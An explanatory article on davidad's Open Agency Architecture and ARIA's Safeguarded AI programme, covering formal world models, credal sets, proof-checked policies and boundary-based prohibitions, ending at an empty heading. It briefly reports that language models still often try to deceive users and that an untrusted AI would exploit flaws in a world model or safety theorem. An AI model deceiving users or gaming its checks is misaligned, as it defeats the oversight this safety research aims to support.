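# Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's explanation of davidad's Open Agency Architecture

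## The 2023 post, the plan in outline and what became of its timetable

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for getting useful work out of very powerful AI without having to trust it. It was proposed by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad". The plan is part of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, even once the systems are more capable than the people checking them. davidad started from the premise that humanity is entering an "acute risk period", years in which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI, and that ending this period would itself take a powerful AI. In December 2022, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* gave davidad's first answer to how to build an AI that could do this ethically and without adding a catastrophic risk of its own.

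davidad's own write-up was hard to follow. He presented it as an early draft, probably worth reading but not as clear or complete as it could be. On 19 April 2023, Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie tried to make it readable in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. One of them later recalled skimming the draft for fifteen minutes, not really understanding it, and concluding that there was no way it would work. They contributed equally and worked from conversations with davidad, who proofread the result. He also wrote much of the annex, which they only lightly edited, so the roadmap there is his, while the criticisms in the main text are theirs.

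A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from what the system has observed so far. A lift's policy, for example, determines whether it goes up, goes down or waits, given its position and the buttons pressed. In *reinforcement learning*, a computer finds a policy by trial and error. It tries actions, collects a numerical reward, such as points for short waits, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. An engineer could run a lift ten thousand times without seeing the doors open between floors and still miss a sequence of button presses that opens them. A proof would cover every sequence that the description of the lift allows, but it would show nothing about worn cables if the description left them out.

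davidad wants that kind of proof for an AI acting in the world at large, which is why so much of the plan concerns writing the description.

### The plan in four steps

Kolly and Segerie compare the first step, understanding the problem, to working out the rules of an unfamiliar game such as chess. Language models close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) draft a formal model of how the world works, and people check the draft and send back corrections. davidad calls these AI systems modellers. Other systems, the elicitors, help people state what they want in the language of the world model, mostly as harms that the AI must not cause. Some elicitors work adversarially, looking for situations that satisfy every written requirement but that people would hate. People also have to choose a pivotal process, the large task the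 AI will carry out to end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie's examples, nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot, suggest that this choice was still very open.

Once the rules of the game are written down, the second step is to devise a plan. Language models suggest rough strategies, and a reinforcement-learning agent trains inside the world model until it has a good policy. The next stage is model checking, an automatic procedure that establishes whether a system meets a formal requirement in every case its model allows. This should produce several policies, and a bargaining procedure chooses among them according to their value to each stakeholder.

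In the third step, people examine the solution with ordinary AI safety tools. They study how the network works internally (interpretability) and try to make it misbehave (red teaming). Kolly and Segerie think interpretability may be unnecessary for preventing extinction if the model checking works; davidad simply expects at least one stakeholder to insist on some. In davidad's draft, the stakeholders also receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide collectively whether to deploy.

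The fourth step is to carry out the plan. The deployed high-level policy writes specifications for narrow agents, each trained for one small job such as a robotic manipulation or a piece of code, and monitors them while they run. Both the policy and the agents have time limits. If the policy turns out to be buggy, people can delete it and repeat the first three steps.

The name reflects this division of labour. Many of the high-level ideas came from the "open agency model" of Eric Drexler, a researcher who had proposed thinking of advanced AI as something like an organisation. Kolly and Segerie likewise describe the OAA as closer to an international agency than to a single agent. The technical precedent was MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, and davidad thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. The precedent is limited, as davidad admits, because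 the whole plan depends on a model that people can read, and MuZero's was not trained to be readable.

davidad rests the plan on four hypotheses.

- *Scientific sufficiency*: people can, with AI help, obtain a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that a group of humans understands as well as they understand existing science.
- *Deontic sufficiency*: there is a set of features of the world's possible futures, understandable to people, such that keeping all of them near zero makes human survival very probable, and keeping them there is feasible.
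- *Model-checking feasibility*: developers can train policies whose behaviour a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence, using AI only to speed the checker up and never to decide what counts as correct, and can do so soon enough for a coalition to switch to the method.
- *Time-bounded optimisation*: developers can set up reinforcement learning so that capable agents work within a time limit and do not lock the world into one course.

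davidad was "pretty confident" of the last and optimistic about the second, and thought all four plausible next to what other long-term safety plans assume. He added an argument that matters a good deal for how to judge the whole thing: if any hypothesis is false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is easy to believe about model checking, where a checker that cannot cope just fails to produce a proof. It is harder to believe about scientific sufficiency. Kolly and Segerie concede that the plan's way of handling uncertainty does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns, and a world model that lacks something nobody thought of could yield a perfectly good proof.

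### Why not let AI do the alignment research?

Kolly and Segerie give two reasons for wanting something this elaborate. First, they assume that neither reinforcement learning from human feedback nor a variation on it will be enough. In this method, people rate a language model's answers, and training pushes the model towards highly rated answers. Second, they do not expect it to be feasible to work out what is going on inside an arbitrary finished network, and think it easier to build up an understandable world model piece by piece. The post presents both doubts as assumptions behind the plan, without much argument.

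They then compare the plan with OpenAI's from the same period, which was to have AI systems do the alignment research. They call OpenAI's plan "meta-level" because it leaves the search for a solution to future AI, and davidad's "object-level" because it specifies what to build. They like some things about davidad's plan, including that a failed attempt would not destroy the world through an AI race. But both plans need AI near the level of AGI, and Kolly and Segerie point out that OpenAI's automated researchers might well come up with davidad's plan themselves.

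The level of AI capability each plan needs decides the comparison. Kolly and Segerie judge that drafting the world model takes AI beyond the level needed to publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They treat that level as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems make better AI systems in a loop. Anybody else with similar AI could therefore start a runaway while davidad's plan was being carried out, and preventing this would take robust global coordination. The plan's expense adds to the difficulty, since the major laboratories would have to agree to stop building ever larger models for at least a year. OpenAI's plan needs AI that can help with alignment research, which looked much more attainable to them, and they concluded that this plan "may still be more realistic".

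They called this the main technical crux. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* replied that it was a strategic crux. The technical ones, in the commenter's view, were whether anyone could build the simulation, whether a good policy could emerge from the sparse training signal it would give, and how to represent overlapping groups such as families and nations in the bargaining. The commenter is right that the crux is strategic, but it still matters, since davidad himself now says the plan no longer works as a strategy because it needs coordination.

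As for delegation, AI systems were already helping to improve AI systems by 2026. In a written conversation that January, davidad said recursive self-improvement had been under way for training data since 2024 and was just beginning for algorithms (Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*). In May, Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated at 2 to 17 weeks of human engineering. Progress in building AI and software does not by itself show that a model can tell a good alignment idea from a bad one.

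### The roadmap

The annex contains a timetable in four stages. It is explicitly the ambitious version, in which everything happens as fast as possible.

| Stage | Date | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic work and proof-of-concept experiments |
| 2. Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies |
| 3. Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and 2028 at the latest | A formal arrangement in which laboratories collectively increase their investment in the OAA |
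| 4. International consortium | By 2029, with talks from 2024 | Joint construction of the OAA |

In the first stage, researchers were to work out a mathematical framework general enough to hold every kind of scientific model and train language models to write models in PRISM, an existing language for probabilistic systems. They were also to fine-tune a language model to guide a model checker, and to build a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" before moving on to electricity grids. The third stage, the one davidad marks as critical, called for a public position paper backed by "legendary names", introductions to the chief executives, and a bargaining mechanism worked out in enough detail to show them.

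davidad did not think success likely. davidad, in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, described the OAA as a research agenda plus a story about how to put the results together, and gave it only about a 30% chance of working in time.

### Safeguarded AI

The stages did not happen in order, because davidad found a funder. He became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that hires directors for a fixed term, typically three years, to define and fund their own research programmes. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million. Its first thesis came out in early 2024. In March of that year, davidad added a note to the 2022 draft calling it largely outdated and dropping "OAA" as a proper name, though he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture.

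The first thesis aimed for much less than ending the acute risk period. Ammann summarises the aim as showing that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and using that example to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The programme's three technical areas were scaffolding (the mathematics and software for writing models and checking proofs), machine learning, and applications. In early 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million to teams of software developers for part of the scaffolding, according to the funding notice in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received money for applications that April, two of them led from Oxford. One team on the programme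 interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

Around the turn of 2025, during LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, one of the two co-authors went through the roadmap stage by stage and concluded that the plan was, "weirdly", on track in its non-technical parts and off track in its technical ones. Among the first-stage projects, a large team of mathematicians at ARIA was working on the general mathematical framework. Nobody had done the model-checking heuristics or Super Mario projects. General progress in AI had more or less enabled language models to write PRISM. The second stage no longer meant much now that ARIA was paying. The co-author called the third "almost here" because davidad had millions to spend and had published the position paper, with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio among its backers.

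That last judgement looks generous. The annex defined the third stage as laboratories agreeing to put more money in, and a government grant and a paper with famous names on it were at most steps towards that. The co-author was much harsher about the technical side, and called the complete absence of prototypes the "number one concern" preventing a recommendation of such safe-by-design agendas to policymakers. The co-author argued that somebody should already have built the toy example if it was simple, and that people ought to know if it wasn't. A second reviewer, who had been sceptical of the agenda from the start, also wanted minimal prototypes aimed at the key doubts, but expected them to fail and saw that as a reason to build them early. The co-author still thought the Open Agency Architecture was the only plan that could produce an AI capable of ending the acute risk period, but that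 it would probably not happen in time.

### The pivot

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Davidad had mentioned to colleagues that he would probably select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the machine-learning skills the programme needed to arrive by default, so a dedicated team to develop them was worth much less. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead.

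ARIA also changed the programme's applications. It had planned to demonstrate, in fields such as energy and logistics, a way of deploying AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. This made most sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the speed of AI progress had falsified that hypothesis. ARIA cancelled the planned second phase of physical-world applications, let existing projects run to their scheduled end, and turned to cybersecurity.

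Faster AI progress therefore helped the plan by producing some of the abilities that Kolly and Segerie had feared would be missing, but hurt it by using up the time in which governments and companies were supposed to reach an agreement.

In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, davidad handed the programme over to Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start (ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026)). He stayed on as a technical adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will instead work on society's resilience by making it much cheaper to prove that software and control systems are correct. A surprising amount of the 2023 plan's detail survives. Researchers are still looking for one mathematical framework for all kinds of models, including those with uncertainty to which no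 single probability applies, and still studying how to draw requirements out of stakeholders and bargain over them. The programme has dropped the pivotal process, and with it the single policy that a world coalition would train, check and deploy. It ends in late 2027, before either of the annex's last two deadlines.

Most of the money since then has gone to work that fits the new thesis. ARIA is putting £22 million, more than a third of the original budget, into eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The targets range from the containers that hold AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, a further call with a cut-off of 31 October 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for security products, which a red team would then attack with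 AI tools.

### davidad's view now

davidad's most recent account comes from a podcast interview of July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. In 2022 he had said the architecture would take five to ten years, which some people found absurdly short; the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy's figure was thirty to sixty. Five to ten years means 2027 to 2032, and davidad now calls that "kind of too late", because a strategy for avoiding dangerous superintelligence would have to be ready already. He still thinks the approach technically feasible, at least for narrow uses where people can reliably audit the requirements. The part he has given up on is the coordination. Everything he did from 2022 to 2025, he says, assumed that all the actors with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt the method or an equivalent. He no longer believes they would, and points to a Reuters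 report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese crash programme to do without the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Whether or not the programme succeeds, he argues, it is credible enough that a general slowdown no longer makes sense to the players.

He has also moved away from the other premise of the 2023 post, that ordinary training will not produce aligned AI. In January he put the remaining risk at 5 to 8%, and by July he put the chance of doom below 5%. His reason is that language models learn from human writing before they learn to pursue goals, and recent ones seem to him to have grasped what it means to be good. Gabriel Alfour disagrees with him in *Dialogue* (2026), objecting that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that long conversations with them are poor evidence because they change the person having them. davidad grants that models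 still often try to deceive their users, and on the podcast he describes his evidence as so empirical that he cannot transfer it to anyone else. Evidence he cannot transfer gives other people little reason to drop the doubts that motivated the plan.

He now expects rogue AI to exist alongside a large amount of aligned AI, and sees the programme's tools as a way for the aligned systems to prove things to one another and cooperate in defence. World modelling remains part of the work. When he spoke in July, there was nothing yet to try out. A document of several hundred pages setting out the theory was due in September, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027.

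## Building a formal model of the world

The world model would grow one piece at a time. In Kolly and Segerie's account, an agenda-setting system, similar to a recommendation engine, suggests which physical phenomenon to add next. A modeller then drafts the addition, and people check it line by line. davidad compares this checking to code review, in which programmers read and comment on a colleague's changes before accepting them. He also wants some modellers to search for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising, such as a dropped glass hanging in the air. A reviewer who had missed the mistake in the equations might well spot it in such a sequence.

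The plan needs version control for the world model, similar to what programmers get from software such as Git. It would record every edit, who approved it, where reviewers defer to one another and where they have agreed to disagree. A chemist might defer to a toxicologist on what dose of a solvent is harmful. According to the annex, each edit should be small enough for one expert in the field to understand completely. But a small edit can affect other parts of the model. If the chemist splits "solvent" into two compounds, every ventilation rule that mentions solvent needs to be checked again. davidad hoped to use mathematical tools for this, including "delta lenses", which translate a change in one description into a change in another description of the same thing.

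davidad cites Google's codebase as a precedent for having people review the whole model. It is several billion lines long, and at least three people have reviewed every line. He allows AI assistants to help, but warns that reading a language model's explanation is no substitute for understanding the formal text. The precedent is good evidence that an organisation can get an enormous amount of text reviewed. However, Google also finds errors when its code fails in use, and finding errors in a model of catastrophes that way could be disastrous. Secrecy could make reviewing harder still. Asked whether outsiders might use the model to train dangerous agents, Gabin Kolly answered that it probably shouldn't be public, and acknowledged that this would make it harder to bring in researchers from many countries.

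davidad insists on readability because he wants everything the AI learns about the world to pass through human understanding before it has large effects. Whatever people can't follow gets thrown away. So do the modellers: in a later comment, davidad explained that developers would discard them and train a completely new policy, with no access to real data, only to simulations from the reviewed model. He thinks this can work for world models even though it would be hopeless for policies. The rules of Go are easy to understand, and the best Go programs still choose moves that nobody can fully explain.

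Kolly and Segerie describe the world model as a cross between Google Earth and two video games, *Grand Theft Auto* and the spaceflight simulator *Kerbal Space Program*. It has to be "multi-scale", which they illustrate with a robot in a room. If the robot is carrying out a chemistry experiment, the model must include the laws of chemistry, or a proof could not rule out an explosion. If there is no experiment, the model usually doesn't need to simulate anything microscopic, and the positions and weights of the objects may be enough. Switching between the two levels is delicate because a robot that is only tidying up might still put two cleaning products in the same bucket. The coarse description therefore needs enough chemistry to determine when to use the detailed one.

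### States, actions and credal sets

The annex defines a world model as a pair of functions. Write *S* for the set of possible states of the world, *A* for the actions available to the AI and *O* for the observations it can receive. The two functions are then

- an observation function, obs: *S* → *O*, which gives what the AI observes in each state;
- a transition, *T*: *S* × *A* → *C*(*S*), which takes a state and an action and returns a credal set of next states. *C*(*S*) stands for the collection of all credal sets on *S*.

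Suppose the robot has to carry a glass flask to the sink. The state includes whether the flask has a crack at the back, but the camera shows only the front, so a cracked flask and a sound one can produce the same observation. Suppose also that the chance of breaking the flask is 1% under one theory of the robot's grip and 5% under another. An ordinary probabilistic model would need a single number. The credal set contains both distributions and every mixture of them, so it covers every chance from 1% to 5%. The set is called "convex" because it always includes such mixtures. The chance of breakage under either theory is ordinary risk, like the roll of a die, and the doubt about which theory is right is Knightian uncertainty.

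To rate a policy, one works out its expected score under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest. The best policy is the one whose lowest score is highest. Here are two policies and two theories:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Equal odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 12 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |

A scores better on average if the two theories are equally likely, but B has the better worst case. If *p* is the probability of theory 1, A's expected score is 2 + 10*p* and B's is 6 + *p*, so A is better whenever *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Somebody who can't say whether *p* is nearer 30% or 60% therefore can't choose by averaging. The worst-case rule gives an answer without a precise *p*, and it isn't always overly pessimistic. If there is good evidence that *p* lies between 50% and 60%, A's worst expected score is 7 and B's is 6.5, so the rule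 picks A. The rule's choice therefore depends heavily on how wide a set of probabilities people consider.

The method is meant for known unknowns. Kolly and Segerie's example is the Black-Scholes model, a standard formula for pricing financial options, which works until there is a kind of crash it doesn't account for. A modeller can include such a crash in the set even though nobody can give a defensible probability for the next one. The method also makes modelling easier to automate, since nobody has to decide how much weight each competing theory deserves.

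It can't do the same for possibilities that nobody has modelled, because the minimum is taken only over what is in the set. Suppose policy B scores −100 under a third theory that nobody has thought of. The calculation still gives B a worst case of 6. People can leave a margin by allowing almost any behaviour from the parts of the world they understand badly, but fewer useful policies will then pass.

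Most of the mathematics here is older than infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed. davidad says he mainly needs credal sets, which people have rediscovered many times under different names. He leaves out a more ambitious extension that does without a fixed line between the agent and the world, because he expects policies based on it to be less safe. Using less of the theory partly addresses a worry that Kolly and Segerie raise. Kosoy had told them that only three people in the world fully understood her sequence of posts on the theory, which is too few for an international project. A chemist reviewing the model wouldn't need to understand the whole theory, but would still have to read ranges of probabilities correctly, which chemists don't usually practise.

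### A language for all the sciences

Kolly and Segerie thought the model too complex to write in Python and expected the project to need a new programming language, possibly based on category theory. This branch of mathematics studies how structures of different kinds map onto one another and how those maps combine. If a chemist's model of a flask and an engineer's model of the ventilation both specify what goes in and what comes out, a framework based on category theory can define how to join them and what follows for the combined model.

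Scientists in different fields write their models in different kinds of mathematics, so davidad wanted a single formalism to cover seven of these kinds, each of which could describe something in the robot's laboratory.

| Formalism | A use in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Random differential equations | A reaction whose exact rate is uncertain |
| Stochastic differential equations | A particle jostled continuously by its surroundings |
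| Stochastic partial differential equations | Heat spreading through turbulent air |
| Continuous-time Markov chains | A pump that may fail at any moment |
| Discrete-time Markov chains | A controller that acts once per tick of a clock |
| Probabilistic graphical models | An alarm that either fire or steam could set off |
| Probabilistic logic programming | Rules about which chemicals must not meet, applied to uncertain facts |

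The language must also allow time, space and state to each be discrete or continuous, in any combination, and must support several explanations of the same thing at different levels of detail.

Some of the mathematics for this did not exist in 2023, and the annex lists the missing pieces as projects for interns. One is to find a setting that supports both calculus and probability. Another is to extend the result from single distributions to credal sets. A third is to find out how much of the existing theory still holds if a Markov process can run for fractional times instead of whole numbers of steps. A discrete-time Markov process is a rule for one step, and applying it *m* times and then *n* times is the same as applying it *m* + *n* times. With fractions, running a process for half a second and then for a third of a second would be the same as running it for five sixths of a second.

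One commenter on the post correctly objected that Python can compute anything another language can, but people also have to read the model, and a checker has to reason about it. The commenter agreed that a language designed for reading might be better. A reader raised the more practical objection that a new language starts with bugs and no libraries. The reader thought fixing this would take about five years of wide use, and that Haskell, an existing functional language, might do instead. Kolly and Segerie placed their hopes in AlgebraicJulia, software that tries to make category theory usable by non-mathematicians. Elsewhere, davidad supported using diagrams in which boxes represent components and wires represent what passes between them.

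davidad once called the modelling framework "the hard part", and it was the part he wanted people to work on first. ARIA's mathematicians did start there, but until they release software to try, no outside chemist can find out whether the language is readable.

### How much of the world has to go in

According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad agreed that the model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They report no cost breakdown, but offer the intuition that people have already built *Microsoft Flight Simulator* and *The Sims*, and that AI will at some point be able to write such games quickly. They say that going through two million scientific papers to find the few that matter is "only a bit more difficult", but the comparison with games leaves out what makes the task hard.

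A game only has to convince its players, so its makers can get away with mistakes that players don't notice. An AI trained in a world model will tend to find such mistakes and build its strategy on them. One reviewer of the post thought it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider, and another reader guessed it would take sixty years rather than six.

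The number of computers in the world adds to the project's cost. A commenter asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in them, or whether people would have to replace them with formally verified machines, which could by itself cost more than a collider. Another reader suggested an easier approach, which is to penalise any action during training that might exploit a flaw, unless the model can rule this out. This would spare the modellers the impossible task of listing every flaw, but nobody in the exchange knew how much useful work an AI could still do under such a rule.

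davidad's case for a manageable model is that it would mostly consolidate science people already understand. The superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, at the planning stage. Nor does the model need a unified theory of physics. If there were a risk of the AI interfering with experiments at CERN, Kolly and Segerie argue, the checking would simply stop it from going near them. "We only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels", they write.

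A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry objected to the word "only". Researchers can't reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor. Simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. The commenter added that people want a superintelligence because it might find designs they would never reach by brute force. Checking such a design could require a simulation that only a superintelligence could run.

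Somebody replied that a specialised neural network could do the job, as AlphaFold does for protein structures. I think this solves the wrong problem, because people can't read such a network, and readability was the reason for building the model.

The modellers would have to treat its predictions as uncertain and surround them with a wide credal set. The commenter proposed having the AI hand over recipes, with a description of what they should do, and letting people try them under strict containment. davidad's design also offers some protection, because a policy trained only inside the model can't have learned to exploit chemistry that the model leaves out, although it could still set off an unmodelled reaction by accident.

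Replying to another question, Kolly narrowed the task further. He gave what he called a very simplified and probably wrong version of davidad's view, in which the aim is to be really sure only that the AI is "locally nice", meaning that it must not hurt people with weapons, remove their oxygen or expose them to radiation. On this view, the model must cover physics and chemistry in fine detail but can treat economics and politics coarsely, and nobody should simulate millions of people. Kolly said he would stay a bit sceptical until he saw a mathematical model of human boundaries or a very convincing prototype.

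This works much better for some pivotal processes than for others. A coarse model of people may be enough if the AI is building machines, but one of the post's two examples was a very persuasive chatbot, which would affect the world only through what people believe and do. davidad proposed putting a high degree of Knightian uncertainty on human decisions. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, asked him how this would stop an AI from spreading propaganda while still letting it do its job, given that almost anything it does will affect people unpredictably.

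Even where the science exists, most of it is not in a form that a computer can run. Kolly and Segerie took hope from early work on automatically translating ordinary language into formal language. The annex proposes producing training data by starting with a large collection of models in a formal language such as PRISM, having a language model describe each one in English, and then training it on the reversed pairs, from English to PRISM.

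AI systems have since become very good at this kind of translation in mathematics, but errors are harder to catch in empirical science. Once people have agreed on the formal statement of a theorem, a small program can check the proof. But a chemical model with the wrong reaction rate still runs, so somebody has to compare it with measurements to catch the error. They also have to know at what temperatures the equation stops holding, which the original paper may not mention. Training on the reversed pairs teaches a language model to write correct PRISM code, but doesn't ensure that the code describes the world accurately.

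### The strawberry theorem and the missing prototype

A commenter on davidad's draft boiled this part of the plan down to a single theorem. It uses a well-known thought experiment in alignment, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and do nothing else of consequence. People first build a model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They interpret it conservatively, as a convex set *C* of models that hopefully contains something close to reality. If *G* is the event that the strawberries are on the plate and nothing else important has changed, the theorem about a policy π is

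P<sub>μ</sub>(*G* | π) ≥ 1 − ε for every μ in *C*,

where ε is a small permitted chance of failure. A capable AI that nobody trusts can search for the policy and the proof, since people only have to check the proof.

The approach depends on the choice of *C*. For any harmful scheme an AI might try, the set must contain at least one model in which the harm is visible, so that the scheme fails the theorem. But if the set allows every molecule of air to move in the worst possible way, the air might rush into a corner of the room, and no policy passes. The commenter hoped that a set could be adversarial enough to expose harmful schemes and probabilistic enough to let some policy pass, but did not claim to know that one exists. They also admitted that finding the policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI, and that the AI doing the search would tend to exploit any weakness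 in the theorem.

The commenter argued that if the idea works, it should also work in a toy world where the only policies that satisfy the theorem pursue their goal in a new and milder way. The commenter reported that davidad agreed and said such a demonstration was on his list. davidad had also agreed with another reader that the work should start with worlds far simpler than ours. In May 2023, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, by Turan, Collins and colleagues, set out a plan to begin with small models for particular fields, which institutions could use to make decisions. davidad and Segerie both contributed to the roadmap, which came from the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit. One of the post's two authors later recalled that people at the institute had tried something, but knew of nothing public.

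The annex suggested an infra-Bayesian "Super Mario" as a small example, but it is not clear what that means. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. The commenter found it worrying that the only part of the plan they knew something about looked like nonsense. On at least one sensible reading, a designer could leave some rules of the game uncertain, such as how high Mario jumps or how fast the enemies move, give a range for each, and train a policy for the worst case within those ranges. Engineers have long studied such problems as robust Markov decision processes. A game like that would show that training against a credal set is practical on a small scale, which Kolly and Segerie listed as an open question. But it would have only one level of description, so it wouldn't test the multi-scale model.

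ARIA later asked for something close to this. In one funding call, it invited self-contained prototypes of the whole Safeguarded AI workflow in progressively harder environments, giving Atari games as the example.

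## Writing down what people want and bargaining over it

A world model only describes what could happen, so people still have to write down what they want to rule out. Under davidad's plan they do this in the language of the world model, with help from the elicitors. A request for safe air, for example, would have to become a requirement that a computer can test, such as keeping the oxygen in every occupied room above 19%. Kolly and Segerie's own examples are that the AI must not increase people's probability of dying and must not physically hurt them. Most of these requirements, called desiderata, are prohibitions, and a few describe the pivotal process. A desideratum applies to a whole trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad argues that if desiderata applied only to states of the world, the ends might always justify the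 means.

davidad himself raises the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long, and asks why the plan shouldn't rely on informal judgement instead. He answers that informal judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He also points to laws, which are increasingly formal bright lines and seem to have done a lot to reduce bad behaviour. But a court can interpret a law when a case comes up that its drafters didn't foresee, whereas nobody interprets a desideratum while the AI is running, so people need to find such cases beforehand.

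Adversarial elicitors search for bad trajectories that still satisfy the listed requirements. For the oxygen rule, one of them might produce a world where everyone has enough oxygen but lives locked in a well-ventilated room. People object, somebody adds a requirement about freedom of movement, and the search starts again. davidad wants to use these reactions only to discover forgotten requirements. Training never rewards a policy for pleasing the reviewers, which removes the usual incentive to fool them. It is hard to know when to stop, because when the elicitors no longer find bad trajectories, the list may be complete or they may have missed some.

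The desiderata also depend on the world model's vocabulary, so they need their own version control. Suppose the model at first treats air as a single substance, and a desideratum requires every room to stay full of it. If the modellers later split air into oxygen and nitrogen, a room full of pure nitrogen might satisfy the old requirement but would kill anyone inside. Kolly and Segerie compare updating the desiderata to "rebasing" in Git, where a programmer reapplies earlier changes on top of a newer version of the code. Git can flag conflicting edits to the same line, but an outdated desideratum might still run without errors while no longer protecting anyone.

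### How short can the list be?

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is davidad's bet that a list short enough for people to understand can still prevent a catastrophe. ("Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions.) Each item scores some feature of a trajectory at zero or below, with zero as the best score. davidad is looking for a property *Q* somewhere between two extremes:

all principles that humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ *Q* ⇒ don't kill everyone.

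An AI that followed all of those principles would satisfy *Q*, and an AI that satisfied *Q* wouldn't kill everyone. *Q* should be much stronger than a ban on killing everyone, since an AI that left one person alive would comply with that ban.

davidad illustrates the idea with hearing. Someone who understands nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The limit works because one number captures most of what makes sound dangerous to the ear. It does nothing about what the sound means, and a quiet voice could still talk a listener out of their savings. Wei Dai raised a catastrophe of that kind, in which AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane, and thought that specifying it might take a full account of human values.

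davidad replied that the AI would only ever argue that a policy satisfies the specification, so it would have no occasion to argue about values. He also expected the model's uncertainty about human behaviour to steer training away from propaganda. But he conceded that somebody could remove that uncertainty on purpose and model in detail how people's nervous systems respond to language. He treats this as misuse, to be prevented by international limits on computing power.

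### Boundaries

davidad expects most of the prohibitions to concern boundaries. The mathematician Andrew Critch uses the word for an approximate causal separation between two regions. His examples, which Chris Lakin collects in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard and a national border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch defines a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of something from the outside. If *I* is the state of a person's body, *E* the state of the surroundings and *B* the state of the blanket between them, then

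P(*I*, *E* | *B*) = P(*I* | *B*) × P(*E* | *B*).

Once somebody knows *B*, they can learn nothing more about the body from its surroundings. Skin only approximates this, since X-rays go straight through it. "Directed" refers to the distinction between influences going in and those going out.

davidad thinks the plan could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, because bullets and viruses come from outside. It probably couldn't keep them from dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the blanket and an AI would have to cross the boundary to treat it. The same problem comes up in Lakin and davidad's dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). A patient may consent to surgery, but under a plain rule against crossing boundaries, an overzealous AI could stop the operation and the patient could do nothing about it. Critch's idea for "boundary protocols" would take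 account of consent. davidad considers them strictly better than his own version but doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

In the dialogue, davidad says he wants to use boundaries to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries won't cover everything, and that clean air and water would probably need separate requirements. He also says the existing formalism's notion of time, a single global clock that advances in steps, is clearly inadequate.

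Kolly had good reason to stay sceptical until he saw a mathematical model of human boundaries or a convincing prototype. A computer can't tell from a general definition which boundary crossings count as violations. One commenter on the dialogue asked how much of a toxin an AI may feed someone before it violates a boundary, and whether a little alcohol or the carbon dioxide in a person's breath is acceptable. Kolly's sketch of the rule also makes an exception for hurting people who are about to hurt someone else, which would need its own formal definition.

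### What prohibitions leave out

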